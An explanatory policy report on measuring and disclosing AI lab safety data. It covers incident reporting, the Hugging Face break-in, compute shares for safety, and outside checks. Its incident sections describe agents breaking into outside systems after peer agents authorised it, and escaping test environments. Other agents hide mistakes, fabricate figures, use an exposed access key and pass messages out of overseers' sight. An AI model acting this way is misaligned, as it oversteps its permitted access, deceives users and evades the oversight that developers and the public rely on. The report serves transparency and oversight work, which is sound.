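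METR used another definition when it compared several companies. In May it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had escaped from test environments, and others had invented results or tried to hide what they had done. This definition includes harmless cases, but someone has to judge whether the agent acted deliberately. OpenAI described a test in which staff told a model to post its results only on Slack, while the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub. The model left its permitted environment and posted them on GitHub. Reviewers could disagree about whether that was a breach or a poor choice between conflicting instructions.

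A dashboard could use several thresholds, reporting the total number of breaches of authorised limits, how many of those a safeguard stopped, and how many caused harm. Readers could then see whether a rise in the total came from minor or serious breaches.

### How OpenAI decides what to publish

OpenAI used a high threshold for reporting incidents until September 2026. That spring, its agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that outside researchers, led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, uncovered the posts. OpenAI already knew about them. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, it had not disclosed them because they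 did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before.

The company then promised a reporting framework, and published it on 16 September with six cases. The framework covers misalignment, which OpenAI defines broadly as behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) and Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the cases:

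- An unreleased research model added instructions to disregard its normal constraints to the summaries it writes to continue a long task. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model left themselves notes to hide mistakes from the user, for example by inventing missing historical data.
- A model looking up earnings in a California county found somebody's exposed access key online and used it without permission. It still could not get the figures, so it made them up.
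- A model had correctly listed the large lakes that a user asked about but needed a web source to cite. It uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that, without asking.
- Models in separate training exercises passed messages through an internal software repository while searching for missing files.
- Agents working together shared a workbook through public file-hosting sites, although their task limited them to local files.

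A count limited to incidents that caused serious harm would exclude most or all of these cases. They are still informative, because a model that hides its mistakes from a user could also hide them from a researcher.

*OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the six cases do not show how often misalignment occurs. CNA adds that they are not a full account of the cases OpenAI knows about. The framework is also unsuitable for counting incidents because it gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. This is sensible for researchers, who learn little from repeated examples of a familiar fault. But a fault that happens every day may lead to fewer reports than one that happened once, and a second episode like the one on the wiki might not qualify.

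Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publication. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, have no fixed deadline, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. Employees overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leadership.

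These tracks sort cases by how much investigation they need, not by how serious they are. A simple but alarming case could appear within six days, while a minor one that touched another company could take months. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the slowest track. The cases that matter most to the public may therefore have no deadline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate procedure for critical safety incidents, which includes reports to outside bodies.

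Publication within twelve business days would be a large improvement. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered the six cases. The most recent was published 38 days after discovery, and several discovered on 25 May were published after 114 days. Detection can take even longer. OpenAI discovered the uploaded citation about seven months after it occurred in October 2025, and a publication deadline would not have shortened that delay. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six cases as behaviour observed in the last six months, which can be true only of the dates of discovery. A dashboard should give the dates of occurrence and discovery for every incident.

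### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident that prompted much of this disclosure took place during tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet against the rules | One team at OpenAI |
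| 4–5 July | Their activity overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident | OpenAI's security team, which did not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 8–12 July | Tests resumed, and agents began communicating again and broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The public |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security team |
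| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, notified Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published their investigations | The public |

The victim disclosed the break-in three days before OpenAI's alert. OpenAI had seen warning signs more than seven weeks before that alert, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the agents' messages meant. The security team rebuilt the service, which incidentally cleared the agents' message board, and testing resumed.

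Hugging Face disclosed that an intrusion had taken place, and OpenAI explained much of the cause in its account of 26 August. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the main test's 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and some looked for the answers in other organisations' systems.

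METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a Redwood Research contractor, concentrated on what the agents thought and how they worked together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report, unlike METR's, quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation, restricted it to the week of the attack and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months, but in less depth. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the AI tools the investigators used to analyse the records accepted the agents' justifications too readily.

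A quarterly dashboard might have shown the break-in as a single incident in the third quarter. Figures on monitoring coverage could have given readers an earlier warning, but only if OpenAI had reported coverage of tests separately. The company was monitoring many of its main training runs and a large majority of its internal coding agents' work, but not the tests that led to the break-in. A count of all breaches of authorised limits might also have included the internet access in late May, if the team that noticed it had recorded it.

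Figures like these could not have shown how the agents influenced one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company. Another agent posted a go-ahead on a message board, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the same board, recognised the activity as wrong and refused to join in. A developer who reads this account, rather than a count of one incident, learns to train agents to distrust instructions from their peers and to stop when a task seems impossible.

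OpenAI has since given responders to its most severe alerts 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. A dashboard could report how often they meet that limit.

### What a record should contain

Chan and colleagues want companies to record six fields for each real attempt by an AI system to subvert research, whether or not it succeeds. The table applies these fields to the July incident.

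| Field | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| What the system tried to do | Break into other systems to find answers to a test |
| When it happened | Agents resumed contact by 8 July and broke in over the following days |
| Context: task, model and level of autonomy | A hacking test; mainly an unreleased research model; reduced safeguards |
| How the company detected it | A security alert on 19 July |
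| Severity | Agents took limited private data from Hugging Face and gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI |
| Why it happened, and whether the system was pursuing a goal | Agents wanted to pass tasks they could not solve; some knew they probably lacked permission |

Severity includes the damage an attempt could have done if it had succeeded. This matters for comparisons, because otherwise a company with good safeguards would have no severe incidents however badly its models behaved. But potential damage is a matter of opinion, and a company could keep its estimates low. A common scale would need a few observable levels. For example, it could separate incidents by whether they stayed inside one test, spread to other company systems, reached outsiders, or caused lasting damage.

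It is also hard to establish why an incident happened. Chan and colleagues warn that an apparent attempt at subversion may come from limited ability or an ambiguous instruction, and that a model's written reasoning may be a misleading justification after the fact. They suggest publishing a summary of the number and severity of incidents, although even that could damage confidence in a company's products.

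Their list has no separate fields for when the company discovered an incident, when it told the people affected, or whether anyone had noticed earlier signs. The July incident is a strong argument for adding all three. OpenAI disclosed it publicly two days after the alert, but nearly two months after the first sighting of disallowed internet access.

### Legal deadlines

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already set deadlines for reporting some incidents to the authorities. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets another.

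| Rules | Deadline | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | A critical safety incident |
| | 24 hours | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| EU code of practice | 2 days | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| | 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach |
| | 10 days | A person's death |
| | 15 days | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
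| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A safety incident |

In September, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the company had signed the EU code, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025. OpenAI's statement is still partly fair, because the legal definitions cover much less than its own framework. Most categories in California's definition require death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. OpenAI's six cases would probably fall below that threshold.

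The EU deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, and California's from when it discovers one. If OpenAI became aware of a serious cybersecurity breach on 19 July, it had five days, until 24 July, to report it. If the sighting in late May had counted, the deadline would have passed before the agents reached Hugging Face. A company that fails to understand what its staff have seen therefore gets more time to report. A regulator could discourage this by asking for both the date of the first warning sign and the date the company recognised the incident.

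Reports under these rules go to officials, so the public may not see them even if a company meets every deadline. A dashboard could show how many of these reports a company has filed and how many were late, without revealing their contents.

### Counts and rates

More agents and better monitoring can both raise the number of reported incidents, even if the models behave no worse:

reported incidents = agent-hours × actual incidents per agent-hour × detection rate

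Here is an invented case in which a company's models improve while its monitoring also gets better:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 30 million |
| Actual incidents per million agent-hours | 2 | 1 |
| Actual incidents | 20 | 30 |
| Detection rate | 30% | 60% |
| Reported incidents | 6 | 18 |
| Reported incidents per million agent-hours | 0.6 | 0.6 |

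Each hour of agent work has become half as likely to produce an incident, although the tripled count suggests a serious decline and the constant reported rate suggests no change. Readers can tell only if the company also publishes its detection rate. Dividing the reported rate of 0.6 by the detection rate shows that the actual rate fell from 2 (at 30% detection) to 1 (at 60%). A company that has no good estimate of its detection rate should at least state which activity it monitored and what it changed since the last report.

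The number of incidents rose from 20 to 30 in this example, so people outside the company would face more danger even though each agent was safer. A dashboard therefore needs to report both the count and the rate.

Some hours of agent work are also riskier than others. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would attack infrastructure during the hacking test, and found that its tendency to do so could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A company could halve its overall incident rate by doubling the routine office work its agents do. Reporting separate rates for testing, training and everyday use would prevent this. The calculation should exclude hours that agents spend waiting for a person, since they would lower the rate without making anything safer.

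Companies also need a rule for what counts as one incident. OpenAI covered 27 altered summaries in one report. In the Hugging Face attack, about 700 agents took part and about 1,200 had communicated, exchanging more than 70,000 messages, according to IT Pro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, citing METR. Cadena 3 gives a figure of nearly 12,000 agents, about ten times IT Pro's figure for those that communicated, so even the size of a heavily investigated incident can be unclear. Counting connected events as one incident, and giving the number of agents involved, would keep a single episode from inflating the total without hiding its scale.

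Small incident counts also vary by chance. If a company averages six unrelated incidents a quarter, it will record nine or more in about 15% of quarters even when the underlying rate hasn't changed. Trends in rare, severe incidents will be even harder to identify, and readers will learn more from an account of each one than from a count.

Old figures will need corrections too. After the July incident, OpenAI applied its newest monitoring methods to old training records and found misbehaviour that had been increasing during training. Discoveries like this belong in the figures for the quarter when the behaviour occurred, marked as revisions, as statistical agencies do with economic data. Otherwise a careful search of old records would make the current quarter look more dangerous than it was.

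### The incentive not to look

Incident counts depend on how thoroughly each company searches, and a company that never checks can report zero. Anthropic searched its past tests only after OpenAI's case became public. CNA reported that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after others had made them public. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

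Voluntary reporting makes it hard to tell whether a company that reports no incidents is safe. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but said he could not be sure because reporting was voluntary.

Aviation has reduced a similar problem by making it safer to admit mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system in the United States for pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes identifying details before sharing the reports. People have less reason to fear what NASA will do with a report because it is not the regulator. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally does not penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA warns that the number of voluntary reports cannot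 show how common a problem is, much as OpenAI did with its six cases. Aviation relies on other data for trends, such as accidents per 100,000 flight hours.

Frontier companies could copy parts of this system. Staff could report incidents to an independent body instead of appealing to their own senior leadership. Regulators could treat prompt reports leniently and punish concealment or a failure to monitor. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation because there are few frontier developers, so the details of an incident may reveal which one was involved. AI agents cannot be expected to report themselves the way pilots do, so the system would depend on monitoring and on employees who notice something wrong.

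Aviation also has an investigator independent of the companies involved. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and courts cannot admit its conclusions as evidence in suits for damages. METR has proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which companies would log incidents systematically and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators could run the models involved and examine their training data to test a company's explanation. With this access in July, METR could have traced the agents' behaviour back to the training runs in May, instead of being limited to the single week that OpenAI chose.

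## How computing power is divided

Training runs, agents, monitors and safety tests all use the same limited supply of compute. A chip being used to test whether a model deceives people cannot be used to train a better model at the same time. How a company divides its compute therefore gives some indication of its priorities and of how fast it is trying to develop better models.

### The main uses

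The largest computing jobs are usually training runs. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text by processing an enormous collection of it. Mid-training adds more carefully chosen material. Post-training turns the result into a usable assistant or agent, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Small-scale experiments and evaluations (tests of what a model can do) also use compute. The rest goes to inference, which is running a finished model for customers or for the company's own staff and agents. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much compute each of these uses.

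Safety work can span several stages in that list. A safety team may train small models, run experiments on them and use agents to analyse the results. To calculate the share of computing power used for safety, a company has to label each job by purpose as well as by stage, and purpose is often much harder to determine.

The split matters for the pace of AI progress because compute used to serve customers brings in money now, while compute used for training and experiments leads to more capable models later. Wheatley quotes another reason from Anthropic, which called compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research and a possible means of slowing it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even rules that aren't about compute depend on knowing where it goes. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points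 out that a company could promise to delay internal deployment of a new model and then run it on chips that nobody monitors.

Compute is an imperfect guide to the speed of progress. A METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* said, in a personal capacity, that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If researchers learn to do the same training with a third of the compute, a company that halves its training compute can do one and a half times as much training as before.

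The company's own agents are probably the fastest-growing use of compute. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling at about that rate. That can't continue for long without taking compute from other uses. If agents used 1% of a company's compute and that amount doubled every month while the total stayed the same, they would use 64% after six months.

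### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic measured how it divided its research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. Mint reports that safety work received about 6% of the compute used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research and development. According to Infobae, safety work includes alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (finding out what happens inside them) and evaluation, and AI-driven research is work done with the help of agents.

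Ghaffary's Bloomberg story *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* wrongly described these figures as the share of Anthropic's computing resources that went to safety monitoring. Anthropic measures the oversight of agents separately from the allocation of compute, and the 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the compute that serves customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) also wrongly reported that AI-driven work accounted for 12% of all research compute.

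Anthropic's two percentages do put a limit on that missing figure. If AI-driven work used a fraction *a* of research compute, its safety part was 12% of *a*, which can't be more than the 6% that went to safety overall:

0.12 × a ≤ 0.06, so a ≤ 0.5

AI-driven work therefore used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute that week. If it used 30%, then AI-driven safety work made up 3.6 of the 6 percentage points of research compute that went to safety. The other 2.4 points came from the remaining 70% of research compute, only 3.4% of which would have gone to safety.

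A large training run may explain the difference between 6% and 12%. It uses a great deal of compute and may involve few agents, so it would lower safety's share of the total without affecting safety's share of AI-driven work. Safety researchers may also use agents more than their colleagues do. Only this second explanation would mean that automation is helping safety research more than other research.

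Anthropic considers its estimates conservative. According to Business Today, the company also cautioned that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute. A researcher might spend a month studying one small model and use almost no compute, while a colleague in pre-training uses thousands of chips overnight. The 6% measures compute rather than research effort, so a dashboard should report the number of safety researchers next to it.

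A single week may also be unrepresentative. If safety work uses six units of compute every week, and other research rises from 64 units in a quiet week to 114 during a large training run, safety's share falls from 8.6% to 5%. The share could jump just before a release, when a company runs most of its safety tests. A company that knew which week it would have to report could move tests into that week. A total for the whole quarter would avoid most of these problems, and the highest and lowest weekly shares would show how much the figure varies.

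### What counts as safety work

The share of computing power a company reports as safety work depends on how it classifies evaluation, even when the work itself is the same. Suppose a company counts 6 of every 100 units of research compute as safety work, including 2 units for testing dangerous behaviour. It uses another 4 units to test general abilities such as programming, and counts them as ordinary research. Its safety share would rise from 6% to 10% if it counted all evaluation as safety work, and fall to 4% if it counted none.

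Many activities could reasonably be counted as both safety and capabilities work. Safety teams can use a test of whether a model can hack into a network to detect a danger, while training teams use it to measure how much the model has improved. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for a policy that would limit the compute companies use to make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield want limits on the activities it covers to slow progress substantially, even if companies redescribe their work to avoid them, and they want experts to agree on most cases. Counting everything a company does as capabilities work would meet these requirements, but would leave no room to shift compute to safety research or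 to customers. They therefore allow some exceptions, such as narrowly defined safety work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that improves capabilities, though they don't worry much about activities that need little compute.

This approach would probably give a lower safety share than a company's own definition. That seems right for a dashboard, because a company that wants to look responsible has a reason to label doubtful cases as safety work, especially if the figure has legal consequences. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027. A company at 18% could meet that cap just by relabelling evaluations that used 3% of its compute as safety work.

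The share also depends on the total a company divides by. Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with an invented company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research, 19% to serve customers and 4% for safeguard classifiers, which are programs that watch for misuse. Another 7% is idle, and the last 2% appears to be customer use that the company also trains on. If all the other research is safety research, the company could choose among these figures:

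| What the company counts as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | All research compute | 6% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers | Research compute and classifiers | 11% |

Anthropic's 6% is the second kind of figure, so it can't be compared with another company's share of all compute. A dashboard would need to define both the numerator and the denominator. Classifiers and agent monitors should be reported separately, because they protect people today but don't produce new knowledge about how to make models safe.

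Companies would also need a common unit. Under the method on Dean and Larsen's website for the proposal, companies would log every job with its purpose, the model involved, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours. They would then weight the chip-hours by type of chip, since a new chip can do several times as much computing in an hour as an old one. If a safety team uses 100 old chips and the rest of research uses 900 new ones that are three times as fast, the safety team's share is 10% by chip-hours but only 3.6% by computing power. A company that gave its safety team the oldest chips could therefore overstate the team's share by reporting chip-hours alone.

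Even a well-defined share can fall for a good reason. If the safety team in the first example found a way to run the same tests and experiments with half the compute, its share would fall from 6% to about 3%.

### When OpenAI restricted one model

OpenAI has not published the share of its compute that goes to safety, but its September snapshot shows how its compute use shifted after it restricted a model. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI briefly shut down a service used for training and restored it with much tighter limits. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

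On 7 August, OpenAI imposed a further restriction, requiring a model called Astra to run in more secure research environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

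OpenAI didn't state how much of the work had been on Astra-class models, but the three percentages are enough to calculate it. The GPUs that other models gained equal 85% of those that Astra-class models lost:

0.172 × other models = 0.85 × 0.592 × Astra-class

other models ≈ 2.93 × Astra-class

Astra-class share = 1 ÷ (1 + 2.93) ≈ 25%

With the earlier total set at 100, the week looked like this:

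| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

Rounding makes little difference to these estimates. If "about 85%" could mean anything from 80% to 90%, Astra-class models had between 24% and 27% of the total, and the total fell by between 1.4% and 3.2%. The total covers only the reinforcement learning jobs that OpenAI analysed, so Astra-class models' share of all the company's compute could be very different.

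A limit on one model can therefore shift work to other models instead of reducing it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* observed that the figures measure what a safety restriction achieved inside a company that wanted it to work. The restriction was meant to keep a possibly dangerous model secure, so the transfer of chips doesn't mean that it failed. The transfer would matter more if the aim were to slow progress, because what researchers learn from experiments on one model can often improve another. A dashboard would need to show both the computing power used for Astra, which fell by 59%, and the total, which fell by 2%.

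The August rule may not have caused the whole shift. Teams were still recovering from the July restrictions, so work on other models might have grown anyway. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the Astra-class compute went to testing safety and security improvements, and some of those tests may have finished. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution and that researchers described finding other uses for the compute.

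Those tests also show that figures from a single period can be misleading. If safety and security tests made up more than half of the Astra-class work, and Astra-class models used about a quarter of the total, then the tests used roughly 13% or more of the compute OpenAI analysed. That is over twice Anthropic's 6%, but the OpenAI figure came from an emergency, covered only reinforcement learning, and included security work that Anthropic's definition may leave out.

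Companies treat the size of their training efforts as commercially sensitive, yet readers can combine three percentages that seem harmless separately to calculate how much of this work involved a model that OpenAI had not released. They can also use Anthropic's 6% and 12% to calculate an upper limit for its AI-driven research. Before publishing a percentage, a company has to check what readers could work out by combining it with the others.

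### Research spending and total compute

Money offers another way to measure the use of compute. Chan and colleagues propose the capital share of research spending:

capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ all research and development spending

The denominator includes pay, compute and other costs. Companies already record these for budgets and taxes, and the standard definitions of research in tax rules could make the figures easier to compare.

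The capital share should rise as AI takes over work from paid staff, but waste and changes in the price of compute also affect it. A company that spends $6 billion on compute and $4 billion on everything else has a capital share of 60%. If compute becomes 25% cheaper, the same chips cost $4.5 billion and the share falls to 53%. The company then appears less automated, although its staff and agents are doing the same work as before.

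The measure also becomes less sensitive as compute budgets grow. OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on compute for research in 2028, according to Investor.bg's *Какво се крие зад финансите на OpenAI и Anthropic преди предстоящите IPO-та*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report based on confidential investor documents. If its other research costs were $10 billion, its capital share would be 92%. If AI then replaced enough staff to halve those other costs, which would be a large change in who does the research, the share would rise only to 96%.

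Neither the capital share nor the safety share shows how much compute a company has in total. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was roughly tripling each year.

When a company's research compute grows quickly, safety's share of it can easily fall while the amount rises. If the total quadruples in a year and safety's share drops from 6% to 4%, safety research gets about 2.7 times as much compute, while all other research gets about 4.1 times as much. Readers can use the amount to judge whether safety research has the resources it needs and the share to judge whether it is keeping up with other research.

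Outside estimates can supply the totals when companies don't, but Chan and colleagues note that estimates based on spending can't show in detail what the compute was used for. If research took half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter, and the July figure of 6% held throughout the quarter, safety research received about $300 million. The half is a guess, and the result changes in proportion to it.

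Companies could at least replace outside guesses about their research compute with real figures. Investor.bg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both show investors their profit with and without the cost of training models, so they must already separate much of their research compute from the cost of serving customers. A company that didn't want to publish dollar amounts could set its research compute in the first quarter at 100 and report later quarters relative to that. This would show growth without directly revealing the scale, although a good outside estimate for any one quarter would let competitors work out the rest.

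## Making the figures comparable and checking them

A quarterly index of research compute would let readers follow one company over time. Comparing two companies is harder because readers need to know that both measured the same thing and that someone outside the companies has checked the results.

### What each figure needs

Each figure on a common dashboard would need six details: a definition of what the company counted, the total used as the denominator, the period covered, the systems covered, an error range showing how far the true value could be from the published one, and a rule for restating old figures when the method changes.

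The table below applies the first five to figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026. The details of Anthropic's figures come mainly from Mint and Business Today.

| | AI-led research, Anthropic | Blocked decisions, Anthropic | Safety compute, Anthropic | Agent time, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 26% | One in 47,000 | About 6% | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday |
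| Definition | Work at AL4 on Epoch AI's scale | Decisions the online monitor blocked | Alignment, interpretability and evaluation | Running time, at eight hours to a workday |
| Denominator | Measured research work, with unclear weights | More than 1 billion decisions | Research compute | Human workdays in the research organisation |
| Period | August | August | 13–20 July | Mid-August |
| Systems covered | Internal records, including Slack | Research and engineering agents | Research and development jobs | Most agent use, but not all |
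| Error range | None reported | None reported | Described as conservative, with no range | None reported |

Published accounts of these figures also include no rule for restating them. The definitions are better, but nobody could use them to compare the two companies, because the companies don't disclose any measurement in the same form.

Using different reporting periods can affect a comparison as much as using different definitions. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. At that rate, two identical companies that measured usage a month apart could publish figures that differ by a factor of two.

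An error range has to allow for both chance and bad grading. Suppose a company grades a random sample of 400 pieces of work and finds that AI led 26% of them. Allowing for chance alone, the real share could easily be anywhere from 22% to 30%. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't correct for grading that was consistently too generous.

Companies need a rule for restating figures because they sometimes discover that an old one was wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic found that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. According to the Russian article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), about 50,000 contractors and 133 million conversations had passed through those platforms. An internal setting had turned off both the filters and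 the logging, so the affected traffic never reached a monitor. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use. But any coverage figure that included those platforms would have been too high for those eleven months, and the company would need to tell readers of the old figures.

### What other developers publish

As of early December 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to have published an automation share, a count of internal agents or a breakdown of compute like those from Anthropic and OpenAI. METR does list Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies with published safety frameworks, and Google DeepMind has also disclosed some information about how it monitors its agents.

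Google DeepMind's safety framework contains thresholds for the automation and acceleration of AI research. The forecasting site FutureSearch notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. A yes-or-no answer is useful, but it doesn't show progress below the threshold, so two companies could both answer "not reached" while one was moving much faster than the other. Their answers also can't be compared unless the thresholds match. Anthropic stated in August that it had not reached its own threshold, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

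Outsiders have compared companies before. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The longest-running comparison is probably the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a research centre at Stanford University started in 2023. It scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models and business. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time.

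The Index also scores companies that don't cooperate. For the December 2025 edition, Google, Meta, OpenAI and four others submitted reports on their own transparency, and the Index team wrote the reports for Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and two more, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A dashboard could similarly give every frontier developer a row and mark missing entries as "not reported", so that refusing to take part would at least be visible.

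*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall may come from changes to the Index, because the team added indicators, made several others stricter and scored a different group of companies. The team could separate the effect of its changes from changes in what companies disclose by scoring one year's companies under both the old and new rules. A dashboard would face the same problem whenever its definitions changed.

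The Index measures disclosure, so a company can score well by openly describing poor practices. It is therefore a better model for judging whether a dashboard is complete than whether a company is safe. For instance, someone could give each dashboard entry one point for each of the six details it includes. Anthropic's figure of 6% for safety's share of compute would score about four, and a figure of 1% would score the same.

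### How outsiders could check each figure

Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce its automation index with their own data and have third parties validate it, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The most direct check is to have an outside evaluator or another company's model regrade a random sample of the work.

The sample has to include work from both sides of the threshold. Suppose a company's model grades 1,000 pieces of work and puts 260 of them at AL4. An evaluator regrades 100 of these and finds that 20 should have been lower. The evaluator also regrades 100 of the other 740 and finds that five should have been at AL4. The corrected total is

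260 × 0.80 + 740 × 0.05 = 208 + 37 = 245

or 24.5%, close to the published 26%. If the evaluator had checked only the work that the company counted as AI-led, the corrected share would have been 20.8%, and the company would have seemed to exaggerate much more than it did.

High agreement between graders is weak evidence of accuracy when one answer is very common. In February, when Claude led less than 1% of the work, a grader that never awarded AL4 would have agreed with a perfect one more than 99% of the time. An outside model may also repeat the first model's mistakes, since both read the same records. If an agent's summary leaves out the three times an engineer had to intervene, both models may wrongly grade the task as led by the agent. Human experts would therefore need to regrade some of the sample and talk to the people who did the work.

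To check the compute figures, an evaluator could take a random sample of job records and rerun the classifier that sorted them into safety and other research. But if a company runs 10,000 jobs and ten of them use half its compute, a random sample of 100 jobs has about a 90% chance of missing all ten. It would be better to examine the largest jobs individually and sample the rest.

An evaluator should also check that the records are complete. A company with 10,000 chips has 1.68 million chip-hours in a week. If its labelled jobs and idle time add up to only 1.5 million, the records leave out about 11% of the total. Rerunning the classifier would not reveal this gap, nor would it reveal a job whose description was misleading.

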